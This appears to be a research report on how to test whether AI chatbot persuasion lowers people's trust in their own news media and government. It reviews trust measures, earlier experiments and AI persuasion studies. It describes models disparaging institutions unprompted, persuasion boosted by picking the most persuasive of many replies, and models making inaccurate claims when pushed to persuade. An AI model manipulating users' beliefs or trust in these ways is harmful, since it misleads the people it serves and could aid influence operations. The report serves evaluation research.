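# Testing whether AI persuasion lowers people's trust in their own news media and government

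## Institutional trust and AI persuasion tests: the basic concepts

A persuasion evaluation tests how much an AI system changes what people believe or do, or how readily it tries to. Researchers usually ask people for their position on a policy, a candidate or a factual claim, let them talk to a chatbot, and then ask again. It is an open question whether they should also measure, as a separate result, how much the conversation changed people's trust in their own country's news media and government.

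Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about a new tax on second homes, which she opposes. The chatbot explains the rates and exemptions, and remarks that the national broadcaster has kept quiet about who will really pay, as it usually does. Afterwards she opposes the tax as firmly as before, but she now believes that the broadcaster lies about it. Researchers who measured only her view of the tax would record no effect, even though she may well discount the broadcaster's next report on an election count or a flood.

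Her view of the tax is an issue stance, meaning a person's position on one policy, candidate or factual claim. That view did not change, but her institutional trust did. Institutional trust is a person's expectation that a body such as a government, court, election authority or news outlet will act competently and honestly. A person may think the tax office is honest but bad at arithmetic, or that the broadcaster's reporters are skilled but dishonest. The remark in the example concerned only honesty. The broadcaster is also one of her own institutions, meaning the government, public bodies and news media of the country where she lives. Whether or not she is a citizen, she pays that government's taxes and relies on those media for warnings, so a change in her trust can change what she does.

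### What institutional trust is not

Trust in an institution is a belief about it, which can differ from how trustworthy the institution is. Gordon (2026), in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*, describes MyCity, a chatbot that New York City launched in 2023 to answer residents' questions about housing, business and workers' rights. It reportedly gave answers permitting landlords to refuse tenants with housing vouchers and shops to refuse cash, both of which are illegal there. A New Yorker who stopped relying on it lost some trust in a city service and was better informed as a result. Interpreting a fall in trust therefore requires evidence about the institution itself, which a survey of the public cannot supply.

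Approval of the party in power is harder to separate from trust, because answers to the standard questions reflect both. The best-known American question dates from 1958 and concerns how often people trust "the government in Washington to do what is right". Bell (2025) compiled the answers in *Public Trust in Government* for the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. In May 2024, under a Democratic president, 35% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans chose one of the two most trusting answers, "just about always" or "most of the time" (both groups include people who only lean towards the party). In September 2025, under a Republican president, the shares were 9% and 26%. The national figure fell only from 22% to 17%, because the changes in the two parties partly offset each other.

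People also seem to view politicians and civil servants differently. *Trust in government is sinking* (Newhouse, September 2026) reported that record shares of Americans called most civil servants competent (65%) and committed to helping people like themselves (61%), while trust in government was falling. A chatbot conversation that makes people angrier at a president could therefore lower their reported trust in "the government" without changing what they expect from the tax office.

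Interpersonal trust, the trust people place in one another, is another separate concept. Gallup, another polling company, measures a political form of it. In September 2026, 51% of American adults trusted their fellow citizens' democratic judgment, the lowest share since Gallup began asking in 1974 (Scribner, 2026, *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters*). In the same survey, 67% trusted their local government and 33% trusted the news media. Trust in fellow citizens was between the two, so it would be a poor measure of trust in either institution.

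### Specific and diffuse support

The political scientist David Easton's distinction between specific and diffuse support, which he introduced in 1965 and reassessed in 1975, helps to sort these cases. Specific support is people's response to what officeholders do, and it rises and falls with results. Diffuse support is attachment to the system, and it can outlast a run of bad results. A voter who thinks the finance minister botched the second-homes tax withdraws specific support. If she concludes that parliament has no right to tax her, she withdraws diffuse support, which is much more serious. The lecture slides *Measurement and Theory of Democratic Attitudes* set out Easton's scheme with three objects of support (the authorities, the regime and the political community) and describe diffuse support as a durable "reservoir".

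Scholars disagree about whether trust is diffuse or specific support. The slides list it under diffuse support, next to legitimacy, the sense that the system fits one's own values. Katz Wisel and Levin (2017), in *Varieties of Political Support in Emerging Democracies*, count evaluations of leaders and institutions as specific support and reserve diffuse support for adherence to the basic principles of a regime. Under the first classification, a fall in trust in the courts means that people have lost some of their underlying goodwill toward the system, while under the second it is a poor evaluation that a good year could reverse. The party swings in Bell's figures suggest that the "do what is right" question, at least, picks up a good deal of specific support, since so many Democrats are unlikely to have changed their minds about the American system of government within sixteen months.

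The two kinds of support are also connected. *Dynamics of Political Support-Alienation*, a study that interviewed the same West Germans twice between 1974 and 1976, tested the idea that people form their attitude to the system early in life and keep it whatever the government does. The data did not support this idea. Attitudes to the system responded to how satisfied people were with its performance, though in a complex way. Two interviews in one young democracy cannot establish much about cause, but the result makes it plausible that many small disappointments together weaken diffuse support. This suggests that a single conversation with an AI is more likely to shift specific support. Researchers interested in diffuse support need to ask about it, and probably need to test repeated conversations as well.

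Easton wrote about political systems, so his scheme applies to news media only by analogy. Roughly, a reader can lose faith in one report or one editor, or can stop believing that professional journalism is a way to find things out. The woman in the example is somewhere between the two, since she thinks the broadcaster lies about the tax but hasn't been asked about the rest of its output.

### Scepticism and cynicism

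Low trust can come from scepticism or cynicism. A sceptic withholds trust until she sees evidence and then adjusts to it, while a cynic assumes bad faith and treats new evidence as further proof of it. Suppose a sceptic and a cynic both rate their trust in a broadcaster at 3 out of 10, and an independent inquiry then finds its tax coverage accurate. The sceptic raises her rating to 5, but the cynic stays at 3 and concludes that the inquiry is lying too. Before the inquiry, no survey question about the broadcaster could have told them apart.

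Researchers can partly tell whether a loss of trust is well founded by asking people about several sources whose reliability they know from other evidence. Discernment is the gap between a person's trust in reliable sources and her trust in unreliable ones. Someone who rates an accurate broadcaster at 7 and a website of invented stories at 3 has a gap of 4. If a conversation about media bias lowers only her rating of the website, to 1, the gap grows to 6 and her discernment has improved. If both ratings fall by 2, the gap is still 4, but she trusts both sources less. This pattern is called indiscriminate distrust, and it is how cynicism would appear in survey data. A test that measured only trust in the broadcaster could not distinguish it from a well-founded loss of trust in that one outlet.

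### How surveys ask, and the levels in 2026

Most of what we know about levels of trust comes from a few fixed survey questions. Gallup asks how much trust people have in newspapers, television and radio to report the news "fully, accurately and fairly". The possible answers are a great deal, a fair amount, not very much and none at all. Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* reports that between 68% and 72% chose one of the top two answers in the 1970s, compared with 28% in 2025, when 34% chose "none at all". Fischer (2026), in *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*, reports a partial recovery in September 2026. Nearly all of it came from Republicans, whose trust rose from 8% to 22% in a year, while Democrats' trust slipped from 51% to 50%.

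Pew asks instead about trust in the information people get from national news organisations, and *Americans' Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (Eddy, 2026) counts everyone who has "a lot of" or "some" trust in it. The Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at Oxford, surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets and found trust in news at its lowest since the series began in 2015. Its American figure, reported by Newsroom America, counts people who say they trust news most of the time.

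The "do what is right" question has the longest record among measures of trust in government. The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit focused on the federal workforce, publishes a yearly figure for trust in the federal government. Another poll measures trust in federal agencies as a source of information about the government, and its two sponsors published the results using different cut-offs. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre, included moderate trust, while USAFacts' *America's public data has a trust problem. Now what?* (2026) counted only "a great deal" and "quite a bit".

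| What Americans rated | Answers counted as trust | Share of adults | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government, to do what is right | "just about always" or "most of the time" | 17% (September 2025) | Pew, in Bell |
| Federal government | says they trust it | 27% (2026), 33% (2025) | Partnership for Public Service, in Gordon |
| Information from federal agencies | at least moderate trust | 44% (2026) | AP-NORC |
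| Information from federal agencies | "a great deal" or "quite a bit" | 11% (2026), 18% (2024) | USAFacts |
| Mass media, to report fully, accurately and fairly | "great deal" or "fair amount" | 33% (2026), 28% (2025) | Gallup, in Fischer |
| Information from national news organisations | "a lot" or "some" | 62% (2026), 56% (2025) | Pew, in Eddy |
| News | trusts it most of the time | about 25% (2026) | Reuters Institute, in Newsroom America |

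In 2026, a quarter, a third or nearly two thirds of Americans trust the news, depending on the question. Much of the spread probably comes from wording and cut-offs. Having "some" trust in a piece of information is a lower standard than trusting the media to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. In the poll on federal agencies, changing only the cut-off moves the result from 44% to 11% for the same respondents. A trust figure therefore means little without its question, and only changes measured with the same wording are worth comparing.

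Poll results can differ even when the wording is the same. In early September 2002, two polls that began or ended within days of each other asked Americans the "do what is right" question. Bell's series lists 38% for the CBS and *New York Times* poll and 46% for Gallup's. Eight points is a large gap between samples of the same public taken so close together, so researchers who want to detect how one conversation changed trust cannot use a national poll as their baseline.

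People also trust some parts of government more than others, so a question that names the court or the tax office is easier to interpret than one about "the government" as a whole. Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control* put trust in the judicial branch at 49% and in the legislative branch at 32%. A year later, Jones (2026), in *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths*, found record lows for all three federal branches, while two thirds of Americans in the same survey trusted their local government.

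### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers get around the baseline problem by randomly assigning participants to different conversations and comparing the groups. Random assignment matters because people differ so much beforehand. The Weidenbaum Center's *Party, Place, and Pocketbooks*, based on surveys up to March 2026, found that Americans' trust in institutions differs by party, geography and personal economic security. If people picked their own conversations, those who already distrusted the broadcaster might choose the one about media bias, and the researchers would mistake their existing opinions for an effect of the conversation. Random assignment spreads such differences about evenly across the groups.

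The treatment group has the conversation under study. The control group has a conversation of the same length with the same chatbot about something unrelated, such as recipes. Both groups are then equally exposed to everything else, including being asked the same question twice and the news, which can matter a great deal. Gallup finished its 2026 survey on 17 September, which Fischer notes was before the White House banned certain news outlets. In an experiment that began before the ban and ended after it, researchers without a control group could have mistaken the ban's effect for the chatbot's.

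Both groups answer the trust question before and after. Comparing each person's two answers removes much of the variation between people, which makes small effects easier to see. Suppose trust in the broadcaster, on a scale from 0 to 100, falls from 55 to 49 in the treatment group and from 55 to 54 in the control group. The treatment group's trust fell 6 points, but it would have fallen 1 point without the conversation, so the conversation caused a fall of 5 points. This 5-point fall is the trust shift, the change in institutional trust that an AI conversation causes, measured against a control group.

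Researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely a group's answers are spread, so that they can compare results from different scales, such as a five-point change on a 100-point scale and a half-point change on a seven-point scale. If the SD is 25 points, a fall of 5 points is 0.2 SD. But in a group whose members already think much alike, the SD might be only 12.5 points, and the same fall would be 0.4 SD even though nobody had changed their mind any more. Reporting the change in both points and SD is therefore safer.

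In the tax example, the chatbot's remark was about the broadcaster, so the woman's loss of trust in the broadcaster is a direct effect. If she also came away trusting the courts less, though nobody had mentioned them, that would be spillover, a change in beliefs about things outside the conversation. Researchers would detect it only if they asked her about the courts.

The instructions to the model matter just as much, because they determine whether a test measures capability or propensity. In a capability test, researchers tell the model to persuade, for instance to make the user doubt the broadcaster, and measure how well it succeeds. In a propensity test, the model gets no such instruction. People ask it ordinary questions about the tax, and researchers check whether it disparages the broadcaster anyway. A model that is very good at undermining trust when told to may almost never do it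 unprompted, while a clumsy one may do it in every tenth conversation.

Capability matters most directly for influence operations, because the people who run them would give the model the instruction themselves. These operations are organised and usually covert campaigns, often by states, to change what a population believes. Propensity matters for everyone else who uses the service. The operator, the company that runs the service, can see in its logs what the model wrote about the broadcaster. A loss of trust is far harder for the operator to observe, because the logs do not contain users' answers to a trust question before and after the conversation, or those of a control group.

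## What lowers trust in news media and government: evidence without chatbots

Social scientists were running experiments on institutional trust long before people could talk to a chatbot. They have exposed people to partisan websites, accusations of election fraud, politicians' attacks on journalists and warnings about misinformation, then measured their trust in the media or the government. The results give a rough idea of how much a chatbot might shift trust. They also show how often trust changes while people's positions on issues do not.

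### Partisan news

Changing someone's browser homepage can lower their trust in the press. In *The consequences of online partisan media*, Guess, Barberá and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,037 American internet users during the 2018 midterm campaign and randomly assigned them to three groups. They asked one group to make Fox News, a conservative outlet, their homepage for a month, and another to use HuffPost, a left-leaning one. The control group changed nothing. Software on the participants' devices recorded about 19 million web visits, so the researchers did not have to rely on people's memories of what they had read.

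The University of Illinois' *Partisan media sites may not sway opinions, but erode trust* reports that during the first week, the HuffPost group did nearly 50 seconds of extra reading a day and the Fox News group about two minutes. These are modest amounts of time, but two minutes a day is a large increase for people who had spent less than 34 minutes a week on news sites.

The researchers interviewed the participants seven times between July 2018 and October 2019. Votes and feelings about the parties hardly changed, although the HuffPost group's views on immigration became more liberal. Trust in the mainstream press fell in both groups within several weeks, and the difference from the control group was still detectable about a year later.

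Both groups also became better at telling recent events from invented ones, according to Princeton University's *Consuming online partisan news leads to distrust in the media* (2021), so this fall in trust was not simply damage. The experiment does not show why trust fell. Perhaps the partisan sites criticised other media, or reading a slanted version of a familiar story made every version look slanted. Conservative hostility to the press cannot be the whole explanation, because HuffPost readers lost trust too.

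### False news

The evidence on fake news is weaker, because most of it comes from people who chose to read fake news. Ognyanova, Lazer and colleagues (2020), in *Misinformation in action*, surveyed 3,000 Americans shortly before and after the same midterms. Between the surveys, 227 of them agreed to let a browser extension record which sites they visited. The researchers counted people as exposed if they opened at least one site on a list of known fake news domains.

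Exposed people ended the month with 5% less trust in the media than similar people who had not visited such sites, after accounting for how much trust each person had at the start. This held for liberals, moderates and conservatives. But exposed people had 4% more trust in political institutions, and 8% more trust in Congress.

This is probably because most of the fake news sites were on the far right, while Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress. Moderates and conservatives who visited the sites had more trust in the government that the sites supported, while strong liberals who visited them had less. If Democrats had been in power, the same stories might well have been linked to lower trust among conservatives. So a story's effect on trust in government can depend on which party is in power.

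Ognyanova and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation. People who were already losing faith in journalists may have gone looking for alternatives. They did find that reading legitimate right-leaning news was not associated with lower media trust, which makes it less likely that conservative reading habits in general explain the result. Another team found the same association between false news and lower media trust in browsing records, but people it assigned to read a false article in an experiment did not think worse of the media afterward. The two results are compatible, because one article is much less than a month's reading. Still, the evidence that false news lowers media trust comes mostly from studies without random assignment, unlike the evidence for partisan news.

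### Claims of election fraud

The best measurement of how direct accusations affect trust in a public institution concerns elections. After the 2018 midterms, several prominent Republicans, including Donald Trump, alleged fraud without evidence while officials were still counting votes. A few weeks later, Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues ran an experiment with 4,283 Americans, reported in *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections*. One group read four tweets making these allegations, another read eight, and a third read four followed by four tweets in which mainstream news organisations corrected the claims. A control group read tweets unrelated to politics. Everyone then answered seven questions about elections, such as whether officials had counted the ballots fairly, and the researchers combined the answers into one score.

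Four tweets lowered confidence in elections by 0.147 SD. On a 100-point scale with an SD of 25 points, that would be a fall of just under 4 points. Eight tweets lowered it by 0.168 SD, which is statistically indistinguishable from the effect of four. Eight tweets lowered confidence by 0.27 SD among Republicans and by 0.34 SD among people who approved of Trump, while Democrats' confidence did not fall measurably.

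The loss was also fairly specific to what the tweets alleged. No group became less sure that ballots were secure from tampering, which the tweets had not questioned. Support for democracy, measured with questions about such things as army rule or a strong leader who ignores Congress, did not change either. The measurements were precise enough to rule out effects much above 0.11 SD in the groups that saw only fraud claims. In Easton's terms, a few minutes of accusations weakened people's confidence in one part of the system without visibly affecting their attachment to the system as a whole.

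The corrections helped little. People who read the accusations with corrections were still 0.092 SD less confident than the control group, and the difference between them and people who read only the accusations could be due to chance. The corrections made a measurable difference on two of the seven questions. Republicans' confidence fell by almost the same amount with corrections (0.176 SD) as without them (0.184 SD).

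Corrections work better on other topics. Nyhan, Stainfield and Weaver (2024), in *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation*, note that they reduce false beliefs about climate change and public health. One possible explanation is that a correction removes a false belief but not the suspicion that came with it, so a person may accept that a particular batch of ballots was fine and still feel that something was wrong with the count. Another is that the election corrections came from outlets that many Republicans distrust. Berlinski and colleagues suggest that conservative publications or Republican officials might have been more effective.

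Events in 2016 suggest that these effects do not simply add up over the thousands of such claims that people come across. Trump alleged fraud repeatedly before that year's election. Researchers who interviewed the same voters several times found no measurable change in his supporters' confidence, and Democrats' confidence rose. After he won, his supporters' confidence rose as well, so winning apparently affected it more than months of accusations had.

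### Politicians' attacks on journalists

In *Populist attitudes and politicians' disinformation accusations*, Egelhofer, Boyer and colleagues tested with 1,330 people whether a politician who accuses one news outlet of lying lowers trust in that outlet alone or in the media in general. The accusations lowered trust in the accused outlet and made its report seem less accurate. Trust in the media in general fell only among people with strong populist attitudes, who tend to see politics as a contest between ordinary people and a corrupt elite. Using the phrase "fake news" didn't change these effects, so the accusation itself seems to cause them. The politician who made the accusation lost hardly any trust.

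Van Duyn and Collier (2019), in *Priming and Fake News*, found a broader effect in the United States. People who had read what politicians and other elites say about fake news trusted the media less and were worse at identifying real news. This looks more like indiscriminate distrust than better judgement. The two results may differ because of the material, since discussing fake news as a general problem, without accusing anyone in particular, leaves readers to decide how far it applies.

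Other experiments found weaker effects. In *Attacking the Gatekeepers* (Van Erkel and Soontjens, 2022), Flemish adults saw an invented tweet in which a political party called a report by VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster, either biased or inaccurate. The party was either the participant's favourite or the one they disliked most. The tweet had an effect only when the participant's favourite party alleged bias. Those participants rated VRT's treatment of that party at 4.07 on a scale from 0 (very disadvantaged) to 10 (very advantaged), compared with 4.51 in the control group. None of the attacks measurably lowered trust in VRT or in the media generally.

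Van Erkel and Soontjens's experiment is too small to establish their conclusion that trust is more stable than perceptions of bias, though the conclusion may be right. The experiment split 344 participants into five groups, and with about 70 people per group, it could reliably detect only effects of roughly half a standard deviation. That is more than three times the average effect of the four fraud tweets, so the experiment could easily have missed a fall in trust of the usual size.

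Attacks can even backfire. Two experiments tested Trump's own tweets calling journalists "fake news". The first found no direct effect. In the second, people who read more of the tweets rated a news story about victims of Hurricane Maria, and its author, as more credible. The effect evidently depends on who makes the accusation. In an interview with the University of Illinois, Van Duyn reported that readers found a news organisation less credible when a fictional politician called an article "fake news" than when the organisation itself used the phrase.

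Williamson's *How politicians' claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability* summarises an American experiment in which politicians who faced a scandal kept more support by falsely calling the story fake than by apologising or staying silent. This gives politicians a reason to keep making such claims, though the tactic worked less well when there was video of the wrongdoing.

Favourable messages can raise trust. In *Restoring trust in truth-seekers*, people who had read editorials defending the impartiality of journalists and the justice system trusted mainstream news more than people who had read about immigration or film trailers, by 0.30 and 0.24 points on the study's scale. The field experiment *Checking facts and fighting back* put similar pieces on a working news site for a week. Fact-checks raised trust in mainstream news when they appeared alongside opinion pieces defending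 journalism, but had no effect on their own. An AI model that explains how a newsroom checks its stories could therefore raise trust, and a test designed to detect only falls in trust would miss this.

### Foreign state broadcasters

The Russian government founded the channel RT, formerly Russia Today, in 2005 for audiences abroad. The evidence that it turns viewers against their own institutions is thin. In *Questioning More*, Carter and Carter (2021) found that exposure to RT made Americans 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to want their country to give up its role as a cooperative global leader. The effect appeared in both parties, and even when the researchers told people that the Russian government funds the channel. Exposure did not change Americans' views of domestic politics.

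Carter and Carter argue that people are easier to persuade about foreign affairs than about conditions at home, which they can see for themselves. A simpler explanation is that RT carries less about conditions at home. An analysis of millions of English-language news articles from 2017 to 2021 found that RT and Sputnik, another Russian state outlet, paid only modest attention to American domestic politics and concentrated on subjects such as the Middle East. A foreign campaign that concentrated on a country's courts or election officials might have more effect on trust in them.

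*Foreign Anti-Mainstream Propaganda and Democratic Publics* (Mader, Marinov and Schoen, 2022) reports eight experiments within a survey of 2,303 people in Germany. For each of several political issues, participants read either the Kremlin's view or the view common among Western politicians and independent media, with or without the source named. The effects on opinion were small and appeared mainly among people who already mistrusted the government, believed in conspiracy theories or paid little attention to politics. Neither naming the Russian source nor presenting the mainstream view generally protected them. The experiments measured opinions on the issues, so they show who is receptive to such messages but not how much the messages lower trust in the German government.

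### Warnings about misinformation

Messages meant to counter misinformation can also make people more distrustful. A research team tested this in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, with about 2,000 people in each place. Participants saw realistic social media posts containing a fact-check, advice on judging the news, or a report about the spread of misinformation. Each type had two versions, one typical of current practice and one designed by the researchers to avoid side effects. Everyone then rated the accuracy of a series of true and false claims and how much they trusted journalists, scientists and other groups.

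Most of the posts made people in the United States and Poland less likely to believe false claims, but many also made them doubt true ones. In the American sample, a fact-check that named the person responsible for a false claim lowered the perceived accuracy of false claims by 0.35 points and of true claims by 0.11 points, which is a reasonable trade-off. Advice on recognising partisan bias had a worse trade-off, because it lowered the perceived accuracy of true claims by about 0.10 points among Americans and did not measurably reduce their belief in false ones. The redesigned versions were mostly no better than the usual ones, and none of the posts had a statistically significant effect in Hong Kong.

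The data do not support the claim that warnings erode trust in institutions, though the result is sometimes read that way. People can briefly become more suspicious of a news item without changing their opinion of journalists. Most of the posts changed neither general trust nor trust in any particular institution. The effects on true and false claims had also disappeared when the researchers followed up with the American participants a week later.

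Thorson (2024), in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*, found in two experiments that news reports about misinformation made people trust news on social media less and print news more, apparently because they came to value traditional journalistic standards. Trust in politics did not change. If news on social media is less reliable than print news, these people became better at judging which news to trust.

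### How stable trust is

Panel studies, which interview the same people over many years, suggest that most people's political trust does not change much. An analysis of six panels from the United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland, covering various periods between 1965 and 2020, found this in every country. In Switzerland, the answers of 58% of respondents stayed within one category on a ten-point scale for 19 years. Changes in people's lives, such as losing a job, made almost no difference. Trust changed considerably more among teenagers and young adults, which fits the idea that people form their basic level of trust early.

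Elections are the main exception. In the Dutch panel, a change of governing parties raised trust among the winners' supporters and lowered it among the losers', and the effect faded after about a year. The party swings in Bell's American figures fit this pattern.

Average trust in a country can fall even if each person's trust stays stable, because less trusting generations can replace more trusting ones. Valgarðsson, Jennings and colleagues (2025) combined 3,377 surveys from 143 countries between 1958 and 2019 in *A Crisis of Political Trust?* They found that trust in representative institutions, such as parliaments, has generally declined in recent decades, while trust in the institutions that carry out policy, such as the civil service and the police, has been stable or rising. This difference is another reason to ask about institutions by name.

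Even so, the right information can change trust substantially, at least briefly. Peyton (2020), in *Does Trust in Government Increase Support for Redistribution?*, used information about political corruption to produce large increases in trust in government in three survey experiments. These results differ from those of the panels because an experiment measures trust minutes after people have read something relevant, while a panel measures what remains after months of ordinary life. Research on scandals also finds that people distinguish between a politician who misbehaves and the institution he works in, which would limit the lasting damage to the institution.

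### What follows from a change in trust

In Peyton's experiments, raising trust in government by a large amount barely changed support for redistribution from rich to poor. The estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero and similar to those from two placebo experiments. The experiments tested a well-known theory that Americans do not demand more redistribution because they do not trust the government to carry it out. Surveys seem to support this theory, since people who trust the government more also tend to support redistribution more.

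Devine (2024) reached the same conclusion in *Political trust and redistribution preferences*, using four experiments in Britain and 19 years of panel data. In the homepage experiment, trust fell while political views mostly stayed the same. Together, these studies are good evidence that people's trust and their positions on issues can change separately, so measuring one is not a substitute for measuring the other.

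Experiments on redistribution do not support the argument that distrust stops governments from tackling large problems by making voters less willing to back the policies. Trust might still matter for policies whose costs come long before their benefits, because voters have to rely more on the government's word that the benefits will come.

Political scientists commonly say that trust makes people more likely to comply with laws and policies, but most of the evidence is correlational and compares people at a single moment. Someone who cheats on her taxes may distrust the tax office because it fined her, and a corrupt local police force may give people good reason both to distrust it and to ignore it. Such data cannot show that lowering people's trust would make them less compliant.

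The data on voting are somewhat better because they follow individuals. *Stable or variable distrust?* used 15 waves of a Dutch panel between 2008 and 2023. A person's level of trust was the strongest predictor of abstaining or voting for anti-establishment parties. People were also more likely to do either when their trust fell temporarily, whatever their usual level. Following the same people over time controls for many of the differences between them, but something else could still cause both the fall in trust and the change in vote. For example, a voter who feels betrayed by a broken promise may both report less trust and change her vote.

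Georgia's two Senate runoff elections in January 2021 were closer to a natural test, as they were held while Trump was claiming that fraud had cost him the presidency. PsyPost's *Trump's election fraud allegations linked to temporary decline in voter turnout* describes a study that found a modest drop in turnout among his supporters, which would have hurt his own party if his claims caused it. Their turnout returned to normal in later elections.

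Kolczynska and Buerkner (2026) compared countries' levels of political trust with experts' later ratings of their democracy. Across all countries, higher trust was linked to better ratings one year later, but the link did not hold beyond that. In countries that were already highly democratic, there was also evidence of a link two years later. Many other things change in a country within a year, so this is far from showing that a fall in trust endangers a democracy.

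### What to expect from a chatbot

These results suggest that a chatbot is most likely to lower trust when it accuses a named institution of dishonesty or unfairness, and that people will mainly lose trust in that institution. The woman who asked about the tax on second homes would trust the national broadcaster less and probably think no worse of the courts. If she has strong populist attitudes, her trust in other news media might fall as well. General advice to watch out for bias is more likely to make her doubt individual claims, including true ones, for only a few days.

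Peyton shifted trust a long way with information about corruption, so accurate information on that subject could have a larger effect than any of this. A large shift in trust therefore doesn't by itself show that the chatbot said anything false.

Accusations should most affect people who already lean towards believing them. In most of these experiments, though, the accusation came with a party label that put off the other side. A chatbot usually has no party label, and some users may treat it more like an expert. Berlinski and colleagues describe an experiment in which Albertson and Guiler (2020) told people that experts considered the 2016 election vulnerable to manipulation and fraud. This lowered confidence in the electoral system and willingness to accept the result. Expert authority may be enough without a party label, in which case a chatbot could influence people who would ignore a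 hostile politician. A chatbot that adapted its criticism to each user's politics could also give everyone an accusation they were inclined to believe. Young users deserve particular attention because their trust is less settled.

A sensible starting guess is that one conversation would lower trust by 0.15 SD, and perhaps by twice that among receptive users. How long the effect would last is much less certain, since few of these experiments followed up with participants. The effects of the warnings were gone within a week. The effect of the new homepages was still there after a year, but those participants had visited the sites day after day. Someone who asks a chatbot about the news every morning gets similarly repeated exposure, so a test of a single conversation could overstate the lasting effect of that conversation and understate the effect of daily use.

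All these estimates are for material that people read or watched. A chatbot can also answer a doubtful user's objections, which might make its effects larger. Measuring any difference requires experiments with chatbots.

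## What AI persuasion experiments measure and how large the effects are

Nearly all experiments in which people talk to a chatbot about politics measure participants' positions on issues, and some also record actions such as signing a petition. One conversation has a large effect on these outcomes by the standards of political persuasion. Its effect on trust in institutions is mostly unknown because published results rarely include measures of trust.

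### What one conversation can do

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant was assigned one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement with statements about it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statements again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

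In the average condition, the conversation moved opinion 9.4 points towards the position the model argued for. People who initially disagreed with that position moved 15.2 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, participants still showed roughly 40% of the original effect.

Some of the features people worry about most made little difference. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than half a point, and a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how OpenAI had trained them after the initial stage were 3.5 points apart.

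The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model. An influence operation would therefore not need the most advanced systems.

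Elections are a harder test, since many voters have already made up their minds. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues told models to argue for one of the two main candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. American participants whose chatbot argued for Kamala Harris were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than those whose chatbot argued for Donald Trump. The corresponding figure for Trump was 2.2 points.

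The effects were larger in Canada (8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre) and Poland (9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki) than in the United States. Americans' views may have changed less because they already knew so much about Trump and Harris. The American conversations also made people who already supported the candidate the chatbot argued for slightly more likely to say they would vote.

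*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants on a $15 minimum wage and in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. Chatbots arguing for the tuition policy raised the share of people who supported it by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a real campaign video.

On the minimum wage, chatbots raised opposition by 13.6 points. The video group saw a blank page because of a technical fault, so the researchers used an earlier study to estimate the effect of an advertisement at 5.9 points. The ranking of the models was fairly stable, with Anthropic's Claude models usually first and xAI's Grok usually last.

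The advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. The extra time may explain part of the chatbots' advantage. People have to choose to talk to a chatbot, while a campaign can show them an advertisement they did not ask for. Still, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites other experiments in which models out-persuaded political consultants and people paid to be persuasive, so the chatbots' advantage is not limited to comparisons with video advertisements.

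These effects can't be ranked by size because the studies measure them differently. Chen and colleagues count someone who moves from neutral to "somewhat agree" as a new supporter, but the same person might move only 15 points on a 100-point scale. The 20-point effect on tuition is therefore not necessarily larger than the 9.4-point average in Britain.

### Facts, and what they cost in accuracy

The models in the British study were most persuasive when they used many facts. Hackenburg and colleagues gave them one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the user's moral values, or present as much evidence as possible. Models told to present evidence had the largest effect, 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

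The researchers then counted the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations, a measure they call information density. Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more opinion change. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across models, instructions and training methods.

An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of the models' claims as more accurate than not. But accuracy fell when the models tried to use more facts. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to present evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

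In the most persuasive conditions, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30%) were inaccurate. The average condition had about one inaccurate claim per conversation. Few users could check that many claims while they talk.

The inaccurate claims do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to keep producing evidence runs out of solid material and starts using weaker material.

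Later results make the role of facts less certain. Chen and colleagues reused the instruction to present evidence and found that it did not increase persuasion overall. It raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more sources and numbers were not associated with more opinion change. Opinion change was most strongly associated with suggestions for concrete action, such as calling a state representative, though models may make such suggestions mainly to people who are already changing their minds.

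Lin and colleagues instead told some models to avoid facts. In Canada, this reduced the increase in intended votes for Poilievre from 7.2 points to 2.5, but had no statistically significant effect on intended votes for Carney or either Polish candidate. Chen and colleagues point out that forbidding facts may make a model worse at conversation generally.

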